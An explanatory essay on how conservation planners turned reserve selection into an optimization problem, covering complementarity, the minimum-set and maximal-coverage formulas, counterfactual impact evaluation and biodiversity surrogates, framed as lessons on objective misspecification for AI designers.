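# Misspecified objectives in conservation planning and their lessons for AI

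## How choosing nature reserves became an optimization problem

A nature reserve is an area of land or sea where the law, or an owner, restricts farming, logging, fishing, mining or building so that wild species can survive there. No government can afford to protect every valuable place, and since the 1980s planners have increasingly used algorithms to choose among them. They divide a region into parcels, record what each parcel contains and what it would cost to protect, and use a computer to search for the best combination. The wider practice, called systematic conservation planning, runs from collecting data to looking after the finished reserves. *Systematic conservation planning* (Margules and Pressey, 2000) gave the account that most later work builds on. It assigns reserves two roles: to sample a region's biodiversity, meaning the whole variety of its living things, and to separate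 that biodiversity from whatever threatens it.

An optimizing algorithm needs an objective, a quantity to maximize or minimize. Biodiversity itself cannot be the objective, because nobody has counted all the species in a region, let alone the genetic variety within them. Planners instead optimize a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they value, such as the number of species on a list or the percentage of each forest type inside reserves. Objective misspecification means giving an optimizer an objective whose best solution is not what its designers want, and conservation planners have done this more than once.

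People who specify objectives for AI systems work on the same problem, since an optimizer can satisfy a written objective in ways nobody intended. Conservation offers them a long and unusually open record to study. Planners have been writing down objectives for four decades, often as formulas of two or three lines. The solutions are maps, so anyone can look up which parcels an algorithm selected and find out what lives there.

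### Scenery and unwanted land

Before planners used algorithms, governments mostly put reserves on land with little commercial value. In the 1970s the historian Alfred Runte argued in his "worthless lands" thesis that the US Congress protected fine scenery in national parks only where the land had little value for mining or farming. Justus and Wakil (2021) recount the evidence in *The algorithmic turn in conservation biology*. In 1864 Senator John Conness of California described Yosemite Valley as "for all public purposes worthless", which counted in favour of protecting it. When Congress created Yellowstone in 1872, it made clear that it would repeal the act if commercial interests emerged. Australia followed a similar course. Royal National Park, founded outside Sydney in 1879, occupied a dry sandstone plateau of no use to farmers, and its main purpose was recreation for the city. Tasmania's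 reserves mostly covered alpine country and buttongrass plains and left out other important ecosystems.

Mountain parks can hold rare species, but there is no reason to expect the best places for wildlife to coincide with the grandest views or the poorest soils. Reserves chosen for those qualities therefore give a lopsided sample of a region's species. Totals of protected land did not reflect this bias. In the Australian figures that Justus and Wakil cite, the protected area grew from 53,947 hectares in 1937 to 249,260 in 1954, though in many cases the reasons had little or nothing to do with plants or animals. After wheat markets improved and the Korean War pushed up the price of wool, the government removed protection from 16,903 hectares between 1954 and 1962.

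### Rules borrowed from islands

Ecologists who wanted a scientific basis for reserves first turned to theory. In 1967, Robert MacArthur and Edward Wilson had argued that the number of species on an island settles at the level where immigration balances extinction, so large islands near a source of colonists hold the most species. In 1975, Jared Diamond treated reserves as islands surrounded by cleared land and derived six design principles, including that large reserves are better than small ones, that one large reserve is better than several small ones of the same total area, and that reserves should be close together and joined by corridors of habitat.

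Planners liked these rules mainly because they could use them without knowing which species lived where. Such data were very scarce. By one 1988 estimate, biologists had identified half a million of the 2.5 to 30 million species in tropical forests.

The preference for one large reserve rested on the species–area curve, S = kAᶻ, in which S is the number of species in an area A, and k and z are constants fitted to data. In 1976, Daniel Simberloff and Lawrence Abele argued that whether one large reserve holds more species than several small ones depends on how many species the small reserves share and on the exact shape of the curve, which varies from one group of organisms to another. In a hypothetical case with z = 0.25, a reserve of half the size holds about 84% as many species as the full-sized one. Two such halves together hold more species than the large reserve if fewer than about 81%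 of the species in each half also live in the other. With z = 0.5, the threshold drops to about 59%. In the mangrove islands that Simberloff and Abele studied, several small areas held more species than one large one. The International Union for Conservation of Nature nonetheless adopted Diamond's principles in its 1980 world strategy, without the few qualifications that Diamond had attached.

Diamond and his critics disagreed about the goal as well as the evidence. Diamond wanted the largest number of species once the reserves had reached their new equilibrium, whichever species those were. Critics such as Chris Margules wanted to secure the particular species living in a region now, in as little land as possible. Perfect data would not have settled the disagreement, because the two goals can require different reserves.

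### From scores to complementarity

British conservationists had meanwhile begun to score sites one at a time. In *The principle of complementarity in the design of reserve networks*, Justus and Sarkar (2002) start their history with Derek Ratcliffe, who published nine criteria for comparing sites in 1971. They write that he was the first to require that priorities rest on explicit public criteria instead of intuition. Ratcliffe's 1977 national review used ten criteria, including size, diversity, naturalness, rarity and fragility, and identified 984 sites in Britain as worth conserving.

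Scores of this kind measure each site in isolation. In 1979, Jamie Kirkpatrick, a geographer working in Tasmania, found that several high-scoring areas shared almost all their species, while some areas with important species of their own scored low.

Ranking sites by species count can lead a planner to choose sites that protect the same species. Suppose a planner can afford two of three sites. Site A holds species 1, 2, 3 and 4; site B holds species 1, 2 and 3; and site C holds species 5 and 6. Ranking by species count selects A and B, which together protect only four species because every species in B also lives in A. If the planner instead takes A first and then the site that adds the most new species, the second choice is C, and the pair protects all six. Complementarity is what a site adds to the sites already chosen.

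Kirkpatrick's procedure divided the central east coast of Tasmania into cells of one square kilometre and scored them for 24 poorly protected plant species. A cell earned 100 points for a species that lived mostly within the study area and grew in no reserve, 50 for one that lived mostly within the study area and already grew in reserves in small amounts, and 25 or 10 for species more common elsewhere. Kirkpatrick selected the highest-scoring cell, assumed that it was now safe, reduced the points for the species in it, and scored every cell again. This mechanical process stopped when the best remaining cell scored less than 30, and it yielded seven priority areas. Kirkpatrick acknowledged that planners choose the weights and the formula subjectively.

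Justus and Sarkar count four independent discoveries of the idea, two in Australia, one in Britain and one in South Africa. They date the first to Kirkpatrick's 1983 article, but Justus and Wakil trace it to a 1980 report. In the British case, Phillip Ackery and Richard Vane-Wright noticed in 1984 that four territories, Sulawesi, Biak, Mindanao and New Guinea, held 69 of the 125 species of milkweed butterfly in the Indo-Pacific region. Fourteen more areas brought the total to 115, and the last ten species needed another five. The first four areas thus added about 17 species each on average, compared with two each for the last five. Planners later met the same diminishing returns whenever they insisted on representing everything.

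### The two basic problems

By the end of the 1980s, planners could state the whole task mathematically, using four ingredients. Planning units are the parcels or grid cells that make up a region, and a plan either selects each one or leaves it out. Open Education Alberta's *Systematic Conservation Planning*, a textbook chapter, gives squares or hexagons of 1,000 hectares or less as the most common choice. Features are what the plan tries to include, such as a species' range or a habitat type. A representation target is the amount of a feature that the plan must include, such as 30% of a species' range. Each planning unit also has a cost, which may be its price, its area, or the income people give up when it becomes a reserve.

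Many of the mapped features are surrogates, which means they serve as proxies for biodiversity nobody has mapped. The textbook's main example is a map of major ecosystem types. Planners who include some of every type assume they have included the habitats of most species, although they can miss species with unusual needs.

With these ingredients the minimum-set problem is to meet every representation target at the lowest total cost:

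minimise Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ

subject to Σᵢ rᵢⱼxᵢ ≥ Tⱼ for every feature j,

with each xᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

The notation follows *Add minimum set objective*, a manual page for prioritizr, a widely used planning program. The letter i numbers the planning units and j the features. The decision xᵢ is 1 if the plan selects unit i and 0 if it does not. Unit i costs cᵢ and contains an amount rᵢⱼ of feature j, and the target for feature j is Tⱼ. Σᵢ means "add up over all planning units". The first line is the total cost of the selected units, and the second requires that those units together contain at least the target amount of each feature. *The Generalized Reserve Set Covering Problem with Connectivity and Buffer Requirements* (Álvarez-Miranda, Goycoolea and colleagues, 2019) writes out the simplest version, in which every site costs the same and every species needs one site, so the task is to find the fewest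 sites that hold all the species.

To continue the invented example, suppose that site A costs 5 and sites B and C cost 2 each. A plan that covers all six species must include A, the only home of species 4, and C, the only home of species 5 and 6, for a total cost of 7. Without the target for species 4, sites B and C would be enough, at a cost of 4. Someone's decision to include that target therefore adds 3 to the cost.

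Often the money runs out before the targets are met. The maximal-coverage problem starts from the money instead and includes as many features as possible within a fixed budget:

maximise Σⱼ wⱼyⱼ

subject to Σᵢ rᵢⱼxᵢ ≥ yⱼ for every feature j,

and Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ ≤ B,

with each xᵢ and each yⱼ equal to 0 or 1.

Here B is the budget and wⱼ is a weight, which planners raise for features they care about more. The variable yⱼ is 1 if the plan counts feature j as represented. The second line allows yⱼ to be 1 only when the selected units contain at least one unit of the feature, such as a single recorded presence. prioritizr's *Add maximum coverage objective* adds a small cost term, which makes the program return the cheapest plan when several represent the same features. With a budget of 5 and equal weights, the best plan for the invented region selects sites B and C and represents five species. If the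 planners give species 4 a weight of 3, site A alone scores 6, while B and C together score 5. The best plan then selects only site A and leaves species 5 and 6 unrepresented.

Neither formula has a term for complementarity. It appears in the solutions anyway, because duplicating protection for the same species would raise the cost or reduce coverage. For this reason, Atte Moilanen has objected to calling complementarity the defining idea of the field. Kukkala and Moilanen (2012) set out the objection in *Core concepts of spatial prioritisation in systematic conservation planning*. They argue that complementarity follows from wanting to cover everything without duplicating effort, and that a method that proposes a whole set of sites at once does not need a step-by-step measure. Other desirable properties do not appear automatically. Álvarez-Miranda and colleagues found that the basic problem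 can produce badly fragmented reserves, since nothing in it rewards choosing adjacent sites.

### What the first results exposed

In 1988, Margules, Nicholls and Pressey published the first complementarity algorithm to run on a computer, which they used to select wetlands on the Macleay Valley floodplain in New South Wales. It first selected every wetland that held a plant species found in no other. Then it took the rarest species still missing and, among the wetlands where that species grew, selected the one that added the most new species. It broke ties in favour of rarer groups of plants, and repeated this step until the selection included all 98 native species. The selected wetlands covered 44.9% of the region. Also requiring each of nine wetland types raised the figure to 75.3%.

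Kukkala and Moilanen quote a definition of efficiency from the same period, E = 1 − X/T, where X is the area needed to include everything and T is the total area. The first plan scores about 0.55 and the second about 0.25. The first is the better plan only if the wetland types do not matter in themselves, and the score does not measure whether they do. Judging plans by efficiency also means assuming that the features outside the chosen sites come to no harm before or after the plan takes effect, which Kukkala and Moilanen warn may often be false.

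Algorithms also made it possible to assess existing reserves. In 1989, Robert Pressey and A. O. Nicholls studied western New South Wales, which had been divided into 128 "land systems" defined by topography, soil and vegetation. They calculated how much land would have to be reserved to include each system at least once. A plan made from scratch needed 7,980 square kilometres, while one that kept the 13 existing reserves needed 11,503, or 44% more. Margules found a similar increase in the mallee lands of South Australia, where including every vegetation type took 69% of the region from scratch and 81.5% with the existing reserves kept.

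These results quantify Runte's thesis, but the size of the penalty depends on the target. When Pressey and Nicholls asked for five examples of each land system instead of one, the two totals were 28,726 and 30,065 square kilometres, a difference of under 5%. Land that is surplus under a modest target can be useful under a more demanding one. Justus and Wakil describe the old reserves as wasting conservation money, but explain in a note that they mean waste relative to the goal of representing biodiversity in the smallest area.

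Tasmanian policymakers acted on all seven of Kirkpatrick's recommendations, although Australian governments had tended to ignore such advice. Kirkpatrick attributed the difference partly to forestry officials' wish to look scientific and partly to the method's minimalism. An objective of reserving the least land was easier to accept, whatever its biological merits, because other conservation groups in Tasmania were making demands that threatened the economy more.

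### Whether the algorithms were progress

The philosopher Stefan Linquist argued in 2008 that the turn to algorithms had arguably not advanced conservation biology. In Linquist's view, ecologists had replaced a flawed theory with quick selection procedures that had less scientific grounding, when the field needed close study of how particular species live. Linquist also called complementarity ecologically unsound, saying that it favors small, isolated reserves, fails to account for the habitats that particular species need, and gives too much weight to species that look rare in the study region but are abundant outside it.

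Justus and Wakil reply that complementarity follows from set theory and a limited budget, so no finding in ecology could refute it. Many philosophers measure scientific progress by the growth of knowledge or by theories that come closer to the truth. Justus and Wakil's larger argument is that progress in conservation biology should be measured by how far it helps to protect biodiversity, because it is an "ethically driven science" that exists for that purpose. They draw on a principle from Alexander Bird, who otherwise defends the knowledge view, that an activity makes progress when it achieves or promotes its aim. By this standard, the algorithms count as progress even though they contain no new theory of nature, because they replaced doubtful rules with a method anyone could repeat, exposed the gaps in existing reserves, and gave governments specific places to protect.

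That case is convincing as a comparison with earlier practice, but its evidence is mostly better representation on paper and governments taking advice, rather than species surviving because of the new reserves. To connect representation to survival, Justus and Wakil rely on Margules's 1989 point that managing reserves well cannot save species the reserves never contained. Representation is therefore necessary, but whether it is enough depends on threats and on what would have happened to the land without protection.

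Justus and Wakil reply to Linquist's particular complaints that if reserves come out too small and scattered, the user can add a rule that favours adjacent sites, and that if a species is common elsewhere, the user should leave it out. These replies are correct, but they move the burden from the algorithm to the person who writes the objective. Justus and Wakil also hold that problems are usually simpler to define in ethically driven sciences than in others, because society has stated the goal and the measures of success are clearer. The dispute between Diamond and Margules over which species to save, and in what land, suggests that a shared wish to conserve biodiversity can leave a good deal undefined.

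### Wrong objective, wrong data, poor solver

In Linquist's best example, an algorithm might select areas with many kinds of frog but leave out the places where the frogs breed, because they spend little time there. Justus and Wakil treat this as a lack of information, since planners who know where the breeding sites are can require the plan to include them. Sometimes they are right, as when the breeding ponds are missing from the map and a survey would correct the data.

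Planners can also produce the same bad plan with a perfect map. Suppose they had mapped every pond but asked only for the largest number of frog species in the selected cells. Then the objective was wrong, and neither more surveys nor a faster computer would help, because the plan without ponds is optimal for that objective.

A third possibility is a poor solver, a search procedure that misses the best solution to the problem it is given. In another invented case, one site has species 1, 2, 3 and 4, a second has 1, 2 and 5, and a third has 3, 4 and 6. A procedure that always picks the site adding the most new species starts with the first and then needs both of the others to cover all six species, even though the second and third would have been enough. K. D. Cocks and I. A. Baird pointed out this weakness of step-by-step methods in 1989, when they planned reserves on the Eyre Peninsula in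 South Australia using integer programming, a technique that can find a provably best answer.

Planners need to know which of these faults they are dealing with, because the remedies differ and the remedy for one can make another worse. If the objective is wrong, a better solver only fits the plan more closely to that wrong objective.

A related danger is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy in the 1970s. A proxy may track the real goal well until someone acts on it. Across an ordinary set of sites, the number of species in museum records may be a fair guide to how many live there. But collectors tend to work near roads, so an algorithm that searches thousands of sites for the highest counts will favour places where collectors stopped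 often. That error involves no cheating, but people whose reputations depend on a measure also have reasons to exploit the gap between it and the real goal. A government that must report how many hectares it has protected can add them most cheaply on land that nobody was going to clear.

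## Stating the goal as a difference made

Governments protect land to keep species and habitats that would otherwise disappear. The first step in writing an objective is to describe that goal without assuming that protecting more hectares will achieve it. Margules and Pressey give reserves two roles, sampling biodiversity and separating it from threats. These roles do not fully define the goal, because a reserve can hold an excellent sample of species in a place that nothing threatened.

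Pressey, Visconti and Ferraro (2015), in *Making parks make a difference*, argue that the purpose of a protected area is to avoid loss. They define its impact as the difference between what happened with protection and what would have happened without it:

impact = condition with protection − condition without protection

The counterfactual is an estimate of what would have happened without protection. Ecologists can survey a protected forest, but they can only estimate how it would have fared unprotected. The idea dates back at least to the debate over large and small reserves. *From displacement activities to evidence-informed decisions in conservation* (Pressey, Weeks and Gurney, 2017) quotes Jared Diamond, who wrote in 1976 that what matters is how many species in a refuge system would be "doomed to extinction in the absence of refuges".

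Two hypothetical parks are equal in size and fully forested at the start. Over ten years, park P keeps 95% of its forest and would have kept 93% without protection. Park Q keeps 70% and would have kept 30%. P ends up with more forest, but protection had a larger impact in Q, where it saved 40 percentage points of forest cover compared with 2 in P. If a hectare of forest is worth the same in both places, protecting Q saved twenty times as much. A minister who saw only the yearly reports on forest condition would conclude that the country needed more parks like P.

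Q has still lost 30% of its forest, and an animal that needs large unbroken tracts may have disappeared as a result. Pressey and colleagues therefore want managers to keep measuring conditions inside parks as well as impact. A park that has prevented much loss but whose species are still declining needs better management or help from outside its borders. If a park's species are thriving but would have thrived without it, the next park should probably go somewhere else.

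### From inputs to impact

Conservation agencies usually track their work with measures that come before impact in the chain of cause and effect. Pressey and colleagues sort these measures into five kinds, all distinct from impact. The examples below are for an imaginary forest reserve.

| Measure | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Money, staff and time | The yearly budget for rangers |
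| Outputs | Countable products of the programme | Hectares declared a reserve |
| Representation outcomes | Features that the reserve contains | Number of forest types included |
| Threat outcomes | Pressure inside the reserve | Snares found on each patrol |
| Biodiversity outcomes | State of species and habitats inside the reserve | Number of monkeys counted |
| Impact | Difference from the counterfactual | Monkeys alive that would have been lost without the reserve |

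A larger budget helps only if managers spend it where it changes outcomes, and governments sometimes spend money mainly to show commitment. Assessors have reviewed the management of protected areas thousands of times, giving heavy weight to staff and funding. Pressey, Weeks and Gurney knew of only three published studies, all on land, that compared the resulting ratings with impact, and none found a relationship. That is too few to show that management makes no difference, and a small sample of marine reserves did suggest a link between resources and ecological results.

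Outputs are popular because anyone can count them with certainty. To show how little can be learned from them, Pressey and colleagues describe a hypothetical forested region, half of it suitable for farming. Reserves cover 40% of the region, made up of 36% that farmers cannot use and 4% that they can. Illegal clearing then destroys a quarter of the protected forest on the farmable land. The reserves have therefore saved forest on 3% of the region, or 7.5% of their own area. Perfect enforcement would have raised the 3% to only 4%, because nobody was going to clear the rest of the protected forest. Real reserves also tend to be residual, meaning they occupy places few people wanted to use.

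Representation outcomes, on which the minimum-set problem is built, add information about what the reserves contain but not about how urgently each feature needs protection. Pressey, Weeks and Gurney compare two ways of scheduling new reserves while farming spreads. In one, planners start with the landscapes that are useless for farming, and farmers convert all the others before planners get to them. In the other, planners protect some farmable land early. The first schedule represents at least as many landscapes at every stage, but only the second prevents any loss. Broad features hide the same problem, because planners can meet a target for a whole forest type using only its steepest and safest parts.

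Counting a species as represented also assumes that a reserve removes whatever threatens it. This is a reasonable starting point for the red wolf, which has a small range and faces threats that reserves can reduce, but Pressey and colleagues list several conditions. The targets must be large enough for the species to persist, including its genetically distinct populations. Protection must be feasible in the chosen places, the rules must restrict the harmful activities, and managers must be able to enforce them. If these conditions hold, wolf numbers inside the reserves should be steadier, or rise faster, than they would without protection.

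The African elephant is a harder case because it ranges widely at low density and its main threat is the demand for ivory, which reserves do little to reduce directly. Its survival also depends on reducing demand, trade and hunting, both inside and outside reserves. A map of the cheapest places to represent elephants doesn't show this, and action against the ivory trade may do the most good elsewhere. An algorithm could therefore meet its elephant target while elephants continued to decline.

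Measuring threats gets closer to the purpose, but poaching may have fallen because prices fell. Conversely, if poaching inside a reserve stays constant while it doubles everywhere else, the rangers look ineffective but may be doing very well. Animal counts have the same weakness, because a species that is recovering across a whole country will recover inside the reserves too, whether or not the reserves contribute anything.

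A comparison can look plausible and still use the wrong counterfactual. In 2009, McDonald-Madden and colleagues proposed measuring progress in Australia by comparing the area of an ecosystem newly protected with the area lost over the same period. Pressey and colleagues object that a government could get an excellent ratio by protecting public land where clearing was already impossible. A government that stopped some clearing on farmland with a small reserve could get a poor ratio, because unavoidable losses nearby covered a larger area.

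### Estimating what would have happened

Evaluators most often estimate the counterfactual by matching. They list the characteristics that affect both where governments put reserves and where people clear land, such as slope and distance from markets. They then pair each protected site in a sample with an unprotected site that has nearly the same characteristics. The condition of the unprotected sites is the estimate of how the protected sites would have fared without protection.

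The estimated effect of protection can depend heavily on which land the reserve is compared with. Suppose, in another invented case, that farmers cleared 2% of a hilly reserve, 40% of the valley next to it, and 8% of unprotected forest that was as steep and remote as the reserve. Comparing the reserve with the valley suggests that protection reduced clearing by 38 percentage points, but comparing it with the similar forest gives a better estimate of 6 points. Pressey, Weeks and Gurney warn against comparing land on either side of a reserve boundary for this reason, since boundaries often follow breaks in slope or soil. Neighbouring land is also a poor comparison when loggers shut out of the reserve move there, because the extra damage makes the reserve look more effective than it is.

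In the best-known early application, published in 2008, Andam, Ferraro, Pfaff and colleagues compared forest in Costa Rica's protected areas with similar forest outside them and allowed for clearing that protection had pushed elsewhere. Pressey, Weeks and Gurney report that about 91% of the protected forest would have survived the 37 years of the study without protection, so the reserves made a difference to the other 9%. Crediting them with all the forest inside them would have overstated their effect about elevenfold. A later study in the Brazilian state of Acre put the difference at 1% or less of the protected area over five years.

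Matching can only balance recorded characteristics. If park officials avoided valleys where they expected trouble from local landowners, and no map shows those expectations, the matched sites may still differ in the way that matters most. Some protected sites also have no close unprotected equivalent, so requiring closer matches leaves fewer pairs to compare.

### What the evaluations have found

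The broadest recent evidence comes from *Earth observation and causal inference in assessing protected area effectiveness* (Papunen, Maeda and Eklund, 2026), a worldwide review of 189 articles that used satellite or aerial data and an explicit counterfactual. These contained 275 studies, counting each measured outcome separately. Most found that protection helped, although small or statistically insignificant effects were common and a few studies found failures. One of the global analyses in the review, *A global assessment of the impact of individual protected areas* (Yang, Vina and colleagues), covered 54,792 protected areas between 2000 and 2015. About 71% of them prevented some forest loss, but together they avoided only about 30% of the total forest loss. Li and colleagues (2024) found a similar figure for habitat loss in general, which was 33% lower in protected areas than in unprotected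 ones.

Most of the studies Papunen and colleagues reviewed concern forests. Just over half measured avoided deforestation, and only 3% dealt solely with other ecosystems. 80% relied on matching, and only a minority tested whether their results held under different assumptions. The review therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that protected areas in forests generally reduce deforestation compared with similar unprotected land.

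Evidence on animals is scarcer. *Role of protected areas in mitigating range loss and local extinctions*, a study of land mammals, reports that areas protected continuously since the 1970s lost 10.3% of their species on average, while areas that never had protection lost 20.7%. A matching analysis supported the result. The loss was 15.8% in areas that gained protection later, about the same as in the zones just outside reserves. *The positive impact of conservation action* (2024) pooled 186 studies of many kinds of conservation measures, including invasive species control. In two-thirds of cases, the action improved the state of biodiversity or slowed its decline.

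Europe is an exception. In *An Evaluation of Protected Area Policies in the European Union*, Earle Grupp, Mishra and colleagues (2026) studied more than 100,000 protected areas that governments created between 1985 and 2019. Because the areas gained protection in different years, the researchers could compare the change in each year's group after protection with the change over the same period on similar unprotected land. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any fixed difference between the two kinds of land. They measured vegetation greenness from satellites and used nighttime light as a sign of human activity.

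The average effect on both measures was close to zero and stayed there for up to three decades after protection. Land protected recently did no better than land protected early. Two patterns may explain this. Governments applied strict rules mostly where there was little pressure to develop, so the rules had little to prevent. Where pressure was higher, protection was usually weak, and 54% of protected areas combined weak rules with higher pressure. Studies of tropical forests, by contrast, have found the largest benefits in well-enforced reserves under pressure. A reserve can have much impact only if the land is under threat and the rules are strong enough to stop that threat.

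Greenness is a rough guide to wildlife. A flower-rich meadow ploughed up and sown with a single high-yield grass can look just as green from space. Earle Grupp and colleagues also found no benefit using land-use maps instead, and their limited species counts showed none either. Their result is strong evidence about land cover but weaker evidence about species. Pressey and colleagues acknowledge that every measure of impact is partly a proxy. A forest, for example, can remain standing after hunters have emptied it of animals. Stating the goal as a difference avoids crediting reserves with what would have survived anyway, but planners still have to choose what to measure.

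### Uncertainty, delay and untouched places

The most obvious objection is that counterfactuals are uncertain. A planner can count hectares exactly, but a forecast of where farmers will clear land in twenty years depends on prices, roads and elections. Pressey, Weeks and Gurney reply that planners must choose between accurate measures that may be unrelated to impact and uncertain ones that are related to it. A planner who leaves out the forecast and counts every protected hectare as saved still assumes that all of them would otherwise have been lost, which is itself a counterfactual and usually a bad one.

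Pressey, Weeks and Gurney suggest asking how a recommendation was tested before relying on it. They place opinions and lists of criteria at the bottom of their scale of evidence, because neither involves an estimate of what would happen without action. Comparisons of how many features different plans represent rank next, and forecasts with and without the proposed action rank above those. Planners can get these forecasts from structured questioning of experts or from computer simulations. A more elaborate simulation is not necessarily more accurate, since each added part brings its own errors.

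Pressey, Visconti and Ferraro support this reply but acknowledge that when planners know little about where threats will occur or what effects they will have, the best strategy may be to represent as many features as possible and ignore threats. Whether a forecast improves a plan therefore depends on how accurate it is, which planners can check by comparing old forecasts with what later happened.

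A second objection is that impact takes years to appear, often longer than a project or a politician's term lasts. In the meantime, managers can monitor threats, provided they compare them with threats on similar land outside the reserve. But this can draw effort towards threats that are easy to stop, whether or not stopping them helps any species. Evaluators can also study old reserves, as in the Costa Rican, European and mammal studies, and use the lessons to predict the effect of new ones. In the mammal study, the areas protected longest had lost the fewest species, which is consistent with benefits that grow slowly, although older reserves may also differ from newer ones in other ways.

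Many conservationists also worry that an objective based on avoided loss would direct all the money to damaged places and leave wilderness exposed until it was too late. *Global prioritization schemes vary in their impact on the placement* describes two well-known global schemes with opposing priorities. The reactive scheme, Biodiversity Hotspots, selects regions that have more than 1,500 plant species found nowhere else and have lost over 70% of their habitat. The proactive scheme, Last of the Wild, takes the least disturbed tenth of each major habitat type in each part of the world and selects the ten largest unbroken areas within that tenth.

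Impact depends on future loss, so it does not inherently favour either scheme, and a place that is intact today can still face a serious threat. Suppose someone proposes a road through the region around park P. If the road is built, P would keep only 40% of its forest after thirty years without protection, and 95% with protection. Protecting P would then have an impact of 55 points, more than Q's 40. But if the road has only a one-in-ten chance of being built, and the impact without the road is still 2 points, the expected impact is about 7 points. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why the two sides need to argue about how likely the threat is and when it would arrive.

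Advocates of early protection often leave those questions open. Almost any remote place might face a threat one day, so the argument can justify protecting land that nobody will ever want. Earle Grupp and colleagues looked for such delayed threats in European areas protected for several decades and found no evidence of them. That result may not apply to the edge of an expanding farming frontier in the tropics, where roads and ranches reach forests that were once remote. Pressey and colleagues note that where threats are severe, strict protection of very valuable land may succeed only partly, and may save less than a reserve in a less threatened place.

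### Values written into the goal

Choosing how many years ahead to look is partly a forecast and partly a judgement about how much the distant future matters. Game, Kareiva and Possingham (2013) argue in *Six Common Mistakes in Conservation Priority Setting* that planners often leave such choices unstated. In their work with governments and charities, the most common mistake they saw was setting priorities before defining the problem. A usable definition needs an objective to maximize or minimize, a list of possible actions, a model of how each action contributes to the objective, and a limit on resources.

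Many stated goals fall short of this. Game and colleagues give the example of a plan to "maintain ecosystem function", which could mean keeping the ecosystem inside an area working or using the area to keep a wider ecosystem working. The two readings can lead to different priorities. Game and colleagues also insist that planners rank actions instead of places or species. A list that names park Q as a priority is incomplete until someone specifies whether the money will pay for rangers, fences or buying out a logging company, because these actions differ in cost and chance of success.

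Scoring systems can also hide planners' values. Game and colleagues reproduce a table from a real planning exercise that combined ratings of a habitat patch's size and surroundings. A patch rated fair on both was rated poor overall. A patch of poor size in very good surroundings was rated good, but a patch of very good size in poor surroundings was rated only fair. The planners may have thought that surroundings mattered more, or that poor surroundings were harder to fix. The table does not show which, so nobody who disagreed could challenge the reasoning.

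Turning words into numbers can have the same effect. One widely used method from The Nature Conservancy, a large American conservation charity, gave 4 points for very good, 3.5 for good, 2.5 for fair and 1 for poor, and averaged the scores for size, condition and surroundings. A habitat rated good on two of these and poor on the third totals 8 points, so it ranks above one rated fair on all three, which totals 7.5. But the choice of 3.5 was arbitrary, and if good were worth 3 points instead, the first habitat would total 7 and rank below the second.

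The same charity later handled a similar problem more openly, when deciding where in Africa to start new projects. Game asked the staff to draw curves showing how they thought a country's priority should change with each of five factors: the distinctiveness of its wildlife, the extent of land clearing, the fragmentation of the remaining habitat, the existing protected areas and the quality of government. The planners turned the curves into formulas and used them to compare the expected return on investment in each country. The result still depended on the staff's opinions, but anyone could see and dispute each one. A strong preference for unbroken habitat, for instance, is legitimate, and drawing it as a separate curve keeps it apart from the scientific question of how much harm fragmentation does.

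## Choosing surrogates and testing what they stand for

Once planners have settled on a goal, they still need to know where the species they hope to save live. Nobody has mapped most species, so planners use surrogates. Rodrigues and Brooks (2007) point out in *Shortcuts for biodiversity conservation planning* that every plan therefore assumes its surrogates work. The gaps in knowledge are especially wide in fresh water. In *One-quarter of freshwater fauna threatened with extinction*, Sayer, Fernando and colleagues (2025) drew on the work of more than 1,000 specialists over 20 years to assess 23,496 species of freshwater fishes, dragonflies, damselflies, crabs, crayfish and shrimps. The specialists had too little information to judge the extinction risk of 23% of these species, compared with 10% of tetrapods (amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals). Sayer and colleagues left out freshwater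 molluscs because only about half of the known species had been assessed.

Planners can choose among several kinds of surrogate, and each comes with its own assumption about the species nobody has mapped.

| Surrogate | What planners map | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known groups | Ranges of birds, mammals or butterflies | Places that matter for these animals also matter for other groups |
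| Threatened species | Ranges of species on official lists | The lists contain the species that most need protection, and others live alongside them |
| Umbrella species | Habitat of an animal that needs a lot of space | Land that is sufficient for this animal also meets the needs of smaller species |
| Habitat types | Kinds of forest, grassland or wetland | Each type has its own set of species, spread fairly evenly through it |
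| Physical environments | Climate, soil, terrain or water chemistry | Different conditions support different species |

Maps of habitats and physical conditions cover a whole region evenly, whereas species records exist only where a naturalist has visited. But two valleys with the same climate and soil can hold different species if a mountain range has kept their populations apart, and a planner working from physical data would treat the valleys as interchangeable. Umbrella species can fail as surrogates if they tolerate conditions that other species do not. A bear needs a great deal of land, but it may do well in a timber plantation where few beetles or orchids can live, so a plan that gives bears enough space could do little for species that depend on old forest.

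### Places with the longest species lists

The simplest way to use a well-known group is to count its species in each place, a number called species richness, and protect the places with the highest counts. This works if places rich in one group are also rich in others, and if rare species tend to live in rich places. *Rare species, the coincidence of diversity hotspots and conservation strategies* (Prendergast, Quinn and colleagues, 1993) tested both assumptions using records of British plants and animals from 10 km by 10 km squares. British naturalists had recorded wildlife so intensively that the data were as good as any in the world, but the paper found no strong support for either assumption.

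*Biodiversity Hotspots* (Reid, 1998) reports how much hotspots in Britain overlapped for butterflies, dragonflies, liverworts, aquatic plants and breeding birds. The researchers defined each group's hotspots as the 5% of squares with the most species from that group. The largest overlap between any two groups was 34%, for butterflies and dragonflies. That is well above the roughly 5% expected by chance, but a planner who protected the butterfly hotspots would still miss about two-thirds of the dragonfly hotspots. Of Britain's rare bird species, 43% lived in none of the richest squares.

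Species richness can be a poor guide to threat or endemism, even within one group. Orme, Davies and colleagues (2005), in *Global hotspots of species richness are not congruent with endemism or threat*, mapped the breeding ranges of all living bird species on a world grid with cells about 96 km across. They selected roughly the top 2.5% of cells by number of species, by number of threatened species, and by number of narrow-range species (the quarter with the smallest ranges). Together the three sets covered 1,275 cells. Only 32 of these (2.5%) were in all three sets, all of them in the Andes, and more than 80% were in just one. When they relaxed the definition to the top 10% of cells, the share in all three sets rose only to 4.8%.

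The cells with the most species held 49% of the world's bird species. The cells with the most narrow-range species covered nearly the same area but held 58%, and they also held more of the threatened species (41% against 27%). A planner who wanted to include as many bird species as possible would have done better to choose cells by their count of narrow-range species than by their total count. This is because the narrow-range cells complement each other better. The richest cells cluster in a few mountain regions and share many of their species, while the cells rich in narrow-range birds are scattered across islands and mountain chains. The median distance between two such cells was 9,469 km, compared with 2,079 km for the richest cells.

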